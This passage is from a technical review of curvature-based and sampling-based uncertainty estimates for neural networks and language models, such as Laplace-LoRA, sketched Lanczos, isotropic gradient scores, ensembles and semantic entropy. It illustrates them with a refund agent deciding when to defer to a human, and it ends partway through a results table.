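This is the squared length of the part of the gradient that the training cases don't account for. The prior precision rescales all scores equally, so it can't change how requests rank, whereas in the Laplace formula it can.

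The drawback is that the score no longer reflects how much data there is. In the two-weight model, the toaster return and the gift subscription both score zero, although the shop has decided 100 toaster cases and only four subscription cases. A subscription would score 1 only if the shop had never seen one. In a large network, curvatures are rarely exactly zero, so someone has to decide how many directions count as constrained. If $U$ contains only the toaster direction, the subscription scores 1 despite the four cases. The cut-off therefore plays much of the role that the prior precision did.

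The developers devised one algorithm for drawing sets of weights from this posterior and another for computing the score.

Drawing a sample means taking a random weight change and removing every part of it that would alter a training output. For 60,000 images with ten outputs each, doing this directly requires inverting a 600,000 × 600,000 matrix. The alternating-projections algorithm instead works through small batches, removing the part that would change the first batch's outputs, then the second's, and so on. Each correction can partly undo earlier ones, so the algorithm cycles through the batches repeatedly. The process converges by a theorem of von Neumann. For networks with far more weights than training outputs, one cycle takes about as much computation as one pass of training.

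As intended, the samples barely changed predictions on familiar data. On CIFAR-10, negative log-likelihood stayed at 0.422, whereas a last-layer Laplace approximation improved it to 0.406. A variant for networks with many outputs reduces computation by preserving only the loss on each training case, rather than all the network's outputs for that case. This variant raised negative log-likelihood to 2.64 and cut accuracy from 89% to 86%.

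The second algorithm, sketched Lanczos, computes the score without storing $U$ in full.

1. It runs a version of Lanczos that keeps only the three most recent vectors.
2. Before discarding a vector, it compresses it. It flips the signs of random entries, applies a Fourier transform and keeps a random selection of the resulting numbers. This short version is called a sketch.
3. Rounding errors make the original vectors overlap, so at the end it makes the sketches perpendicular to one another.
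4. For a new case, it sketches the gradient in the same way and measures the overlap with the stored sketches, which replaces $\lVert JU \rVert^2$ in the score.

Sketching works because random compression of this kind approximately preserves lengths and angles. The required sketch size grows with the number of directions and outputs, but only logarithmically with the number of weights. If a network has 200 million weights and there is enough memory for three full-length vectors, a standard low-rank method can keep three directions. With sketches of a million numbers each, the same memory holds about 400 directions.

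The developers compared methods at this budget by asking how well each score separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The table gives AUROCs.

| Weights | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Sketched Lanczos | Low-rank Laplace | Diagonal Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Digits | Clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 40,000 | Clothing | Digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 200,000 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
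| 4 million | Faces | Food | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 4 million | Faces | Faces from held-out classes | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 200 million | ImageNet | Eight held-out classes, average | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Sketching beat the standard low-rank method in all but the smallest network, so the extra directions helped. In the smallest network, both methods did worse than guessing and gave images of clothing lower uncertainty scores than the digits the network was trained on. This may be because the score starts from the squared length of the gradient, so images with short gradients get low scores however unfamiliar they are.

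A shop's new product line is more like the held-out classes than like pictures of food shown to a network trained on faces. On ImageNet, the AUROC for individual held-out classes ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes. The developers trained only one network of this size. An agent using this uncertainty score would detect some new categories but treat others as routine.

### Keeping only the strong directions

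The opposite choice is to keep variance only in the directions of highest curvature. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) find a few of these directions with the Lanczos algorithm, draw weights from the Gaussian within them, and run the full network with each draw. They add directions until the 90% intervals from these draws cover 90% of held-out data.

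Under the standard Laplace formula, the variance in a strongly constrained direction is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training cases. As cases are added, these directions soon contribute almost no variance, so reaching the target requires weaker ones. On a simple curve-fitting task, the method needed 31 directions with 50 training points and 43 with 1,000. Weak-curvature directions have large variances, so the draws strayed too far from the trained weights, as in Roy and colleagues' experiments. The intervals became wide and erratic, and the average prediction drifted away from the curve. Linearizing the network fixed the drift, but with 1,000 points, even when the method used 50 directions, its 95% intervals covered only about 40% of the data.

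Edeling and Coveney stop the posterior variance from shrinking as data accumulate by computing the posterior from the average loss instead of the summed loss. With this change, two directions were enough on the curve-fitting task, and three were enough on a concrete-strength dataset with a network of about a million weights.

This method has serious drawbacks for deferral. Under this scaling, the score would stay the same even if a shop collected a hundred times as many cases of every kind. The intervals came from weight changes alone but had to cover noisy measurements, so the calibration counted some of the noise as epistemic uncertainty. The method also leaves out directions with no curvature, which may be the only ones that matter for a kind of request the agent has never seen.

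Even along the strong directions, the weights can move too far from their trained values. Edeling and Coveney applied the method to a network with 1.6 million weights that writes chemical formulas for molecules. Of 10,000 outputs, 8,692 were valid with the trained weights. When the weights varied along three directions, 8,732 were valid under the standard scaling, but only 4,435 under the average-loss scaling.

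### Choosing an approximation

Several of these tests estimated curvature from only a fraction of the training data. On the driving detector, K-FAC estimated from 5% or 10% of the data flagged about as many inaccurate objects as K-FAC estimated from all of it. For the molecule network, the strongest direction was usually much the same whether it was estimated from 2,000 or 10,000 of the 1.25 million training molecules. But a small sample can miss rare cases. A random 5% sample of the shop's records would leave out all four gift subscriptions 81% of the time, and the agent would then defer requests it had learned to handle. Sampling each category of request separately avoids this.

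For an agent with one decision logit, a last-layer score is a good place to start because it takes the least computation. If it fails to flag a category that the shop deliberately left out of training, eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC or sketched Lanczos is worth the extra backward pass. The table below lists the computational requirements for a network with $d$ weights, where $k$ is the number of directions and $s$ is the sketch size or the number of selected weights.

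| Method | Numbers stored | Cost per query | Training data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | $d$ | One backward pass per output | One pass, or a sample |
| K-FAC | About $2d$ for square layers, more for others | One backward pass per output, plus small matrix products | One pass, or a sample |
| Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC | About $3d$ for square layers, more for others | As for K-FAC | Two passes |
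| Last layer | Square of the number of last-layer weights | No backward pass | One forward pass |
| Subset of weights | $s^2$ | One backward pass per output | One pass, after choosing the weights |
| Low rank by Lanczos | $kd$ | One backward pass per output, plus $k$ dot products | About $k$ passes |
| Lanczos with averaged remainder | About $kd$ | As for low rank | $k$ passes, plus those for the random probes |
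| Kernel posterior by alternating projections | $d$ per sample | One linearized forward pass per sample | Several passes per sample |
| Kernel posterior by sketched Lanczos | $d + s(k+1)$ | One backward pass and one sketch per output | About $k$ passes |
| Active subspace | $kd$ | One forward pass per sample | $k$ or more passes, or a sample, plus held-out cases |

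## Curvature scores for language models

K-FAC, Lanczos and the other approximations need the training cases. A shop that builds its refund agent on a downloaded language model has the weights but usually not the training text, which developers rarely release. The shop can fine-tune a small adapter on its own decided cases and fit a posterior over the adapter's weights alone, or it can leave the model unmodified and assume that every weight is equally uncertain. Both methods need gradients, so a shop that rents a closed model through an API can't use either unless the provider computes the score.

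### A posterior over an adapter

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a layer with input $a$ and output $h$,

$$h = W_0 a + BAa$$

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and a rank of 8, the LoRA adapter consists of two matrices, $A$ (8 × 4096) and $B$ (4096 × 8). Training adjusts their 65,536 entries instead of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

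Yang, Robeyns and colleagues fitted the first Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). Their method, Laplace-LoRA, has four steps.

1. Fine-tune the adapter in the ordinary way. The trained adapter weights become the centre of the Gaussian.
2. Treat $A$ and $B$ as two separate layers and compute a K-FAC approximation of the Fisher matrix for each. One of the two K-FAC matrices is only 8 × 8, but the other is 4096 × 4096, as large as the frozen weights. The method therefore keeps only the strongest directions of the large one and updates them batch by batch, without ever storing the full matrix.
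3. Choose the prior precision that makes the training labels most probable, or tune it on held-out cases.
4. Linearize the network in the adapter weights and average the softmax over logits drawn from the resulting Gaussian. Formulas that skip the drawing did considerably worse, perhaps because they ignore correlations between the logits.

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023, with about 6 million adapter weights and six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. On the smallest version of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, ordinary fine-tuning gave 67.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 31.2%. Laplace-LoRA cut the calibration error to 2.1%, with accuracy at 67.3%. An ensemble of three separately trained adapters reduced the error only to 24.7%, and a Laplace approximation for the output layer alone reduced it to 22.8%. Laplace-LoRA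 used 1–5% more memory than ordinary fine-tuning and took about 1% more time if the curvature was computed once.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, achieves most of these large gains in calibration. It divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on held-out cases. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for tuning, the average calibration error over the six tasks was 18% for the fine-tuned model, 6.4% with temperature scaling and 4.8% with Laplace-LoRA. The average negative log-likelihoods were 1.42, 0.60 and 0.57. When a question has two possible answers, dividing by a constant can't change how cases rank by the model's confidence. So temperature scaling achieves most of the improvement on these measures without helping an agent choose which two-way decisions to defer.

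The gains also shrank on unfamiliar material. After fine-tuning on elementary science questions, the model answered about 37% of law questions correctly with or without the Laplace approximation, though Laplace-LoRA reduced the calibration error on them from 35% to 25%. A refund agent whose confidence was still that far from its accuracy on new kinds of request could keep many cases that it should hand to a human.

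### Experts and smaller subspaces

Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) fits the Laplace approximation to the second of the two layers inside each expert, without an adapter.

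Each expert has its own K-FAC matrices, which sum contributions only from the tokens routed to it. The weights of an expert that received few tokens keep nearly their prior variance, so a request that depends on that expert can get a high score. This is a sensible way to detect unfamiliar requests, but the method assigns no uncertainty to the routers, and an unfamiliar request may well go to the wrong expert.

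Dialameh and colleagues reported that their method had lower calibration error than Laplace-LoRA on all six tasks for both models they tested. Their figures need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. For Qwen1.5-MoE, most of the numbers for the comparison methods are identical to those Yang and colleagues had published for LLaMA2-7B. For DeepSeekMoE-16B, every method's accuracy on the small WinoGrande set is exactly 3.0 points higher than for Qwen, with identical standard deviations, which separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce.

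*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek et al., 2026) uses a posterior over far fewer parameters. It writes the change to a weight matrix as $ARB$, where $A$ and $B$ come from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix and $R$ is a small square matrix with 64 entries at rank 8. The posterior covers only $R$, even in versions where fine-tuning also adjusts $A$ and $B$.

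One such version trained about 10 million weights on LLaMA2-7B but used only 16,000 numbers for its posterior, against 5.6 million for Laplace-LoRA. Its calibration errors on three question sets were 6.5%, 4.6% and 6.4%, compared with published figures of 6.4%, 5.4% and 7.4% for Laplace-LoRA. The choice of directions mattered more than the form of the covariance, and random directions generally did worst. Such a small posterior is enough because correcting a model's overall level of confidence takes little information, which fits the temperature-scaling result. Recognizing an unfamiliar request may take much more.

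Dubovik and colleagues also ran a test closer to what deferral requires, but its posterior was a Gaussian fitted to the path of the weights late in training, with no curvature calculation. They used an adapter to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a smaller language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then checked whether its uncertainty distinguished this task's sentences from those in two unfamiliar datasets. Epistemic uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.64, while total uncertainty had 0.73 and 0.74. The same type of adapter with no posterior had 0.70 and 0.84. A deferral trigger has to recognize unfamiliar text, and splitting off the epistemic part made this harder.

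*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model, a network that scores answers as a stand-in for human preference, and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from each score. In a test with a 70-million-parameter reward model, the penalty made the system less likely to pick answers that scored highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

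### What the frozen weights leave out

An adapter posterior treats the billions of frozen weights as exactly known. The gradient in the variance formula covers only the adapter, so gaps in what the model learned in pretraining don't directly add to the score.

Suppose a frozen weight that responds to "recipient abroad" has a variance of 0.74 after pretraining. An adapter weight responds to "subscription", and training on 100 of the shop's decided cases has reduced its variance to 0.10. If the two weights are independent, the logit for a subscription sent abroad has a variance of 0.84, but the adapter score is only 0.10 because it leaves out the frozen weight. Another thousand domestic subscriptions would push the score towards zero without reducing the frozen weight's variance of 0.74.

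The score can also be too high. If all the shop's cases were in English, a routine toaster return in French may depend on adapter directions that no case constrained. The score then rises, even if the model learned plenty of French in pretraining. An adapter score measures how unfamiliar a request is relative to the fine-tuning cases. That may be good enough for an agent whose difficult decisions depend on the shop's own policy, which the model could learn only from those cases. The score is a poor guide when the decision depends on general knowledge, such as customs rules.

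### Scoring an unmodified model

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, score a model without fine-tuning it or estimating any curvature. They linearize the probability $p$ that the model gives to its chosen output. Let $g$ be the gradient of $p$ with respect to all the weights, written as a row. The variance of $p$ is then about $g\,\Sigma\,g^\top$, as in the Laplace method. Their further assumption is that the covariance is isotropic, meaning that every direction in weight space has the same variance $\sigma^2$. Setting $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$ gives

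$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx \sigma^2\, g\,g^\top = \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

The constant $\sigma^2$ multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't affect how cases rank, and Grünefeld and colleagues set it to 1. The epistemic score is the squared length of the gradient, which takes one backward pass. Their aleatoric score is $p(1-p)$, which needs only the forward pass.

Under this assumption, the score in the two-weight refund model does not account for the amount of data. A toaster return and a gift subscription both had an approval probability of 0.90, so the gradient of that probability has length $0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.09$ for each. Both requests therefore score $0.09^2 = 0.0081$, although the shop had decided 100 toaster cases and only four subscriptions. The Laplace variance of the subscription's probability was about seven times as large as the toaster's.

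The score also depends heavily on the model's confidence. For a yes-or-no decision, the gradient of the probability $p$ is the logit's gradient multiplied by $p(1-p)$. If the logit's gradient stays the same, moving $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the score by a factor of about 640. A confident error is therefore likely to get a low score, whatever caused it.

The main theoretical argument for the isotropic assumption is that nearly all directions in a large network are so flat that the prior precision, a constant added to the curvature, alone determines their variance. Grünefeld and colleagues cite work on large language models in which this constant was much larger than the curvature.

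That is true of a typical direction, but not of a familiar case's gradient. The training cases' gradients make up the Fisher matrix, so they tend to lie along its steep directions. Suppose there are 1,000 directions, one with a curvature of 99 and the rest with none, and the prior precision is 1. The covariance is isotropic in 999 of them. But a toaster return whose gradient has length 1 along the steep direction has a true variance of 0.01, while its isotropic score is 1. Familiar cases can still get lower scores if training has shortened their gradients, and Grünefeld and colleagues cite research suggesting that stochastic training does this.

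The gradient score was tested on small artificial problems, where long simulations could approximate the exact posterior. In six classification problems, the rank correlation between the score and the simulated variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. A Laplace approximation, computed for three of the six, did hardly better than the score. On a curved regression problem, where the steepest direction had about 15,000 times the curvature of the flattest, the rank correlation was 0.81 for the score and 0.97 for the Laplace approximation.

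The agreement also changed with model size. On one problem, the correlation was 0.97 for a model with 12 weights, fell as low as 0.66 in mid-sized networks, and rose to 0.87 at about a million weights. In networks of up to 67 million weights it stayed at 0.96 or above, but the reference there was a simpler posterior that ignores correlations between weights, which makes agreement with an isotropic score less surprising. Nobody has an exact posterior to compare with at the size of a language model.

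### Curvature from stand-in data

A shop could try to estimate the curvature of an unmodified language model from other text, such as its own message archive. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that this can be worse than assuming no curvature.

Stand-in data constrain the weights that the model uses to process them, so the score is too low on the topics they cover. In one experiment, Grünefeld and colleagues trained a small network to separate concentric rings, a symmetric problem, then computed its curvature from only the top half of the training points. The average uncertainty was a twentieth as high in the top half as in the bottom half. The bias reversed when they used the bottom half as stand-in data. The isotropic score was nearly the same in both halves.

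They repeated the test with DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories. They computed the curvature of its last layer from posts on a single subject, then compared the resulting uncertainty with that from a pooled sample. The table gives the ratio of the two for each kind of test post, scaled so that each row averages 1. If the single-subject posts were a perfect substitute for the pooled sample, every entry would be 1.00.

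| Source of the curvature | Science | Computers | Recreation | Politics and religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| None (isotropic) | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Science | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| Computers | 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 1.88 |
| Recreation | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 1.15 |
| Politics and religion | 1.01 | 1.88 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

Each single-subject source gave its lowest ratio on its own subject. Adding subjects usually helped. Of the four combinations of three subjects, two were more even than the isotropic score, but one was much worse. Someone without the original training data can't tell in advance which combination is safe.

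The Fisher matrix needs no real labels, so the shop can compute it from messages that nobody has answered. If the archive contains a thousand unanswered questions about gift subscriptions, they add to the curvature as if they had been answered. The agent then looks certain about a policy it never learned, and may not defer to a human when it should.

Still, the newsgroup test gives only limited support for the isotropic score. The correlation with the pooled ranking was 0.979 for the isotropic ranking and between 0.920 and 0.962 for the single-subject rankings. These high correlations suggest that curvature had little influence on the ranking in this layer. The argument for ignoring curvature also doesn't apply when the shop has the relevant training data, as it does for an adapter.

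### From tokens to a whole answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own probability and gradient. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities, which shrinks exponentially with length, so Grünefeld and colleagues use the average token probability instead. Its gradient is the average of the token gradients $g_1, \dots, g_T$, and the score becomes

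$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_t g_t \Big\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\sum_t \lVert g_t \rVert^2 + \sum_{t \ne s} g_t\, g_s^\top\Big)$$

The second sum measures whether the tokens depend on the same weights. For example, if the gradients of two tokens both have length 1 and point the same way, the answer scores 1, because a change in the weights would raise or lower both probabilities together. The score is 0.5 if the gradients are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. One backward pass through the whole answer gives the total, without a separate pass for each token.

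Averaging over tokens can hide an agent's uncertainty about its decision. Suppose the refund agent writes 51 tokens: 50 of polite boilerplate with almost no gradient, and the word "approve". The message's score is then about 1/2,600 of the score "approve" would get by itself. An agent that puts its decision inside a long message or tool call should therefore score only the tokens that carry the decision, such as the verdict or the amount.

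### How well the gradient score finds wrong answers

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the score on four open models, from the 1-billion-weight OLMo to Phi-4, using questions from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. TriviaQA contains factual questions, such as what an autobiography is called, while TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. They compared the score with other methods, including self-assessment, in which the model estimates the probability that its answer is true after seeing several alternatives, and semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. The table gives average AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

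| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric, $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic, squared gradient length | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both parts combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The epistemic score by itself was close to guessing on TriviaQA and little better on TruthfulQA. The combined score ranked first on TruthfulQA, but most of its advantage came from the aleatoric part, which needs no gradient. Adding the epistemic part raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA and made no significant difference on TriviaQA. Results also varied by model. For Phi-4, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA and 0.42 on TriviaQA, which is worse than guessing.

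Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of question. A model can be as confident in a false fact as in a true one, whereas a misconception involves two competing plausible answers. They suggest that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for finding false statements than researchers had assumed. But the results would fit equally well if squared gradient length were a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty in these models.

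The method's main advantage is speed. Excluding the time to generate the answer itself, it ran 46 to 107 times faster than the comparison methods, which have to generate five or ten additional answers. For Phi-4, computing a score took 0.15 seconds on one data-centre GPU, compared with 6.7 seconds for self-assessment. This is fast enough that an agent could compute a score at every step.

A threshold for this score does not carry over from one model to another. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from the scores of three models and applied it to the fourth, where it did no better than chance and sometimes worse. Each model has its own unknown $\sigma^2$, and correcting for the overall size of the weights didn't help. A shop that replaces its model would have to set the threshold again from new labelled cases. Because $\sigma^2$ is unknown, the agent also can't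 tell whether its uncertainty about a request is mostly epistemic or mostly aleatoric, so it can't use the two scores alone to decide whether to defer or to ask the customer. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the results vary too much for reliable use on individual predictions.

### Learning from labelled gradients

If gradients carry some information about errors, a classifier might learn to extract it. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) trains such a classifier.

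1. They attach a fixed reply to each question, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and compute the gradient of the loss on that reply in every layer. The model's own answer plays no part in this step.
2. They sort a set of questions by whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or gave no answer, and average the gradients in each group. This gives a reference direction per group and layer.
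3. For a new question, they measure the cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference directions, layer by layer.
4. A small neural network, trained on labelled questions, turns these similarities into a prediction.

Across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion weights, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on TriviaQA was 0.81 to 0.86. Semantic entropy reached 0.74 to 0.81 and needed far more computation. The gradient step roughly doubled the time per question. Limiting it to the last five layers increased the time by half instead and lowered AUROC by at most 0.02. These results aren't directly comparable with the 0.52 for squared gradient length, because the two experiments differed in difficulty. Semantic entropy scored only 0.55 in the earlier one.

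Grad Detect does not estimate posterior variance. It uses cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length, the only quantity that determined the isotropic score, and it uses no covariance matrix or prior. Its classifier learns how often questions with similar gradients led to wrong answers. It can therefore learn to flag a false fact that the model learned with high confidence, which a variance estimate would miss. It can also learn to flag ambiguous questions, so a high output doesn't mean that more training data would help.

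The cost rule for deferral needs an error rate, and a calibrated version of this classifier could supply one. Because the replies are fixed, the prediction is available before the agent writes anything. For the same reason, the classifier can't distinguish between two actions the agent might take on the same request, such as refunding 20 dollars or 900. It also needs labelled examples of the agent's own successes and failures. If those examples cover only requests about toasters and kettles, the classifier will still return an error estimate for the first request about a gift subscription, but nothing in its design ensures that the estimate will be high for an unfamiliar kind of request.

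## Ensembles and sampling compared with curvature

An agent can also get an uncertainty score without computing curvature. It can run several versions of the network and measure how much they disagree, or draw several answers from one version and compare them. The two methods look similar, but they give high scores to different requests.

In the gift subscription example, half of the plausible versions give "approve" a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01. Suppose the shop's policy is to refuse, and the deployed version gives "approve" 0.99. If the agent samples ten answers from it, there is a 90% chance that all ten are "approve". Because the answers agree, the score is low and the agent wrongly pays out. If the shop instead consulted five separately trained versions, the chance that all five would favor the same answer is only 1 in 16.

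On the lamp-or-kettle message, by contrast, ten sampled answers split roughly evenly, while every version gives 0.5. Output sampling therefore gives a high score when the agent should ask the customer and a low score when it should defer to a colleague.

Output sampling estimates $H(p(y \mid x, \hat w))$, the entropy of a single version's predictions. Drawing more answers makes this estimate more accurate but never brings in a second version, so it can't recover the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is the epistemic term in the entropy identity from the first section. Output sampling can still detect some ignorance in practice, because a model that hasn't learned an answer often spreads its probability over several, but it fails when the model puts most of its probability on one wrong answer.

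### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several models that start from different random weights and train separately. For language models, the members are usually adapters on one frozen base model. The agent averages their probabilities and computes the mutual information over the members.

An ensemble's main advantage is that its members can reach different minima of the loss. In the network with output $w^2 + wx$, where the Gaussian covered only one of the two solutions, ten members trained from random starting points would reach both with probability 511/512.

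But an ensemble can also miss uncertainty that the Laplace approximation captures. With weight decay, the loss for the logistic model with one toaster weight and one subscription weight has a single minimum, so members trained to convergence on the same 104 cases all reach the same weights and never disagree. The Laplace approximation still gives the subscription a much higher variance than the toaster. Training each member on a different random sample of the cases would restore some of the disagreement.

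*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a more general result. In its construction, all the training cases are of one kind, and the answer for another kind depends on a coin flip that those cases don't reveal. In the shop's terms, the data contain only toasters, and the subscription policy could be either "approve" or "refuse". Adding more toasters would never reveal which, though one decided subscription would. If training leads every ensemble member to the best available prediction, they all give subscriptions a 0.5 probability of approval, so they agree perfectly despite a full bit of epistemic uncertainty.

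Young also analyses members that fit their training data exactly and leave the unconstrained directions as they were at the start. Their variance on a new case $x$ is

$$\tau^2\,\lVert P x \rVert^2$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random starting weights and $P$ keeps only the part of $x$ that the training data don't constrain. For a linear model, this is the kernel posterior's score multiplied by $\tau^2$. Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the variance without any change in the data, so the starting scale has the same role that the prior precision has in the Laplace formula. An ensemble avoids the curvature calculation, but its score still depends on a setting that engineers usually choose for other reasons.

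### Dropout and variational adapters

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training, runs the network several times and measures how much the outputs vary. It needs only one trained model.

The variation depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights, and not directly on the amount of data. In the two-weight model, with both weights held at 2.2, dropping input features at a rate of 10% gives a logit variance of

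$$2.2^2 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.54$$

for a toaster and for a subscription alike. Training with dropout can change the weights in ways that partly reflect the data, but nothing guarantees that an unfamiliar request will get a higher score.

Variational methods learn a distribution over the weights during training. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) gives each entry of an adapter's $A$ matrix a mean and a variance. At each step it draws a set of weights from this distribution, which I will write as $q$ in the objective it minimizes:

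$$-\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(\text{data} \mid w)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The first term of BLoB's objective favours weights that fit the data. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by $\beta$, penalizes distributions far from the prior. If the loss were quadratic, the weights did not interact and $\beta$ were 1, the best variance for a weight with curvature $\lambda$ and prior precision $\alpha$ would be $1/(\lambda + \alpha)$, as in the Laplace approximation. The methods differ when the loss is not quadratic, because BLoB measures the loss at sampled weights, whereas Laplace extrapolates from one point. Both still place one Gaussian around one solution.

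ScalaBL uses far fewer variances than BLoB because it inserts a short random vector between the adapter's two matrices. With a rank-8 adapter, it needs 8 variances per layer, compared with BLoB's 32,768 for a layer with 4096 inputs.

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds random noise to the weights of a trained adapter and searches for the largest noise level that barely worsens the loss on a reference dataset. For small noise, the average increase in loss is proportional to the sum of all the curvatures, so the search reduces the whole curvature matrix to one number. TFB scales the noise to be equal in every direction of the adapter's update. Equal noise on the toaster and subscription weights would give both requests the same logit variance, a weakness TFB shares with the isotropic gradient score.

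### Semantic entropy and P(True)

Semantic entropy is the most developed form of output sampling. The system draws several answers from the model, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If the model approves a refund in seven of ten answers and refuses it in three, the entropy is 0.88 bits, regardless of how each answer is worded. However, *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that a high value doesn't identify the cause of the uncertainty.

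P(True) is a form of the self-assessment described in the previous section. The system prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and takes the probability of the word "True". P(True) can catch an error that the model makes every time, if the model assigns a low probability to "True" when judging that answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on repeated errors. For each question, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more. They classed a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They measured how well each score separated right answers from each type of error, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

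| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Errors that repeat every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy could hardly have done well on repeated errors, since Tan and colleagues chose errors on which the model's samples agree. The other rows are more informative. Even the classifier, which had labelled examples and access to the model's internals, was worse at detecting repeated errors than other errors.

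Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many or slightly more errors that repeated across samples. Output sampling may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. However, these models are from 2024, and the questions test factual recall rather than an agent's decisions.

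A second model helps detect errors that the first model repeats. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. When Tan and colleagues added the second model's activations to the classifier, its AUROC on repeated errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. Several adapters on one frozen base would probably help less, because they would all inherit any false fact the base learned in pretraining.

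### The Bayesian Adaptation Gym

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared the methods that vary the weights, keeping conditions the same. They used rank-8 adapters to fine-tune Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and vision-language versions with 2 to 8 billion. Every method that requires samples used ten, which for the ensemble meant ten adapters. The results are averages over four random seeds.

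The comparison also included temperature scaling. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, ordinary fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight model gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.35. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.22, about the same as BLoB (0.22) and ScalaBL (0.21), and better than Laplace (0.25), TFB (0.27) and the ensemble (0.29).

Samplawski and colleagues argue that such tests can't show much, because the base model already knows most of the answers. On ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. With so little to learn, a Bayesian adapter mainly corrects the model's overall confidence, which temperature scaling already does.

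The Bayesian methods helped most when training data were scarce. The table shows the calibration error, in percent, of the 4-billion-weight model on WinoGrande after fine-tuning on four amounts of data.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.4 | 26.8 | 21.0 | 7.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.0 | 27.0 | 20.8 | 7.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 26.9 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 6.2 |
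| TFB | 23.4 | 22.0 | 12.7 | 5.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 13.6 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Laplace | 14.0 | 13.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| BLoB | 13.4 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| ScalaBL | 17.5 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Laplace did well here, and dropout made almost no difference. Temperature scaling had the advantage of 30,164 labelled validation examples for setting its constant. A small shop with only 160 decided cases would have to hold some of them back to do this.

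On ARC-Challenge, Laplace became less well calibrated as the models grew, while ordinary fine-tuning improved. The figures are again calibration errors in percent.

| Method | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
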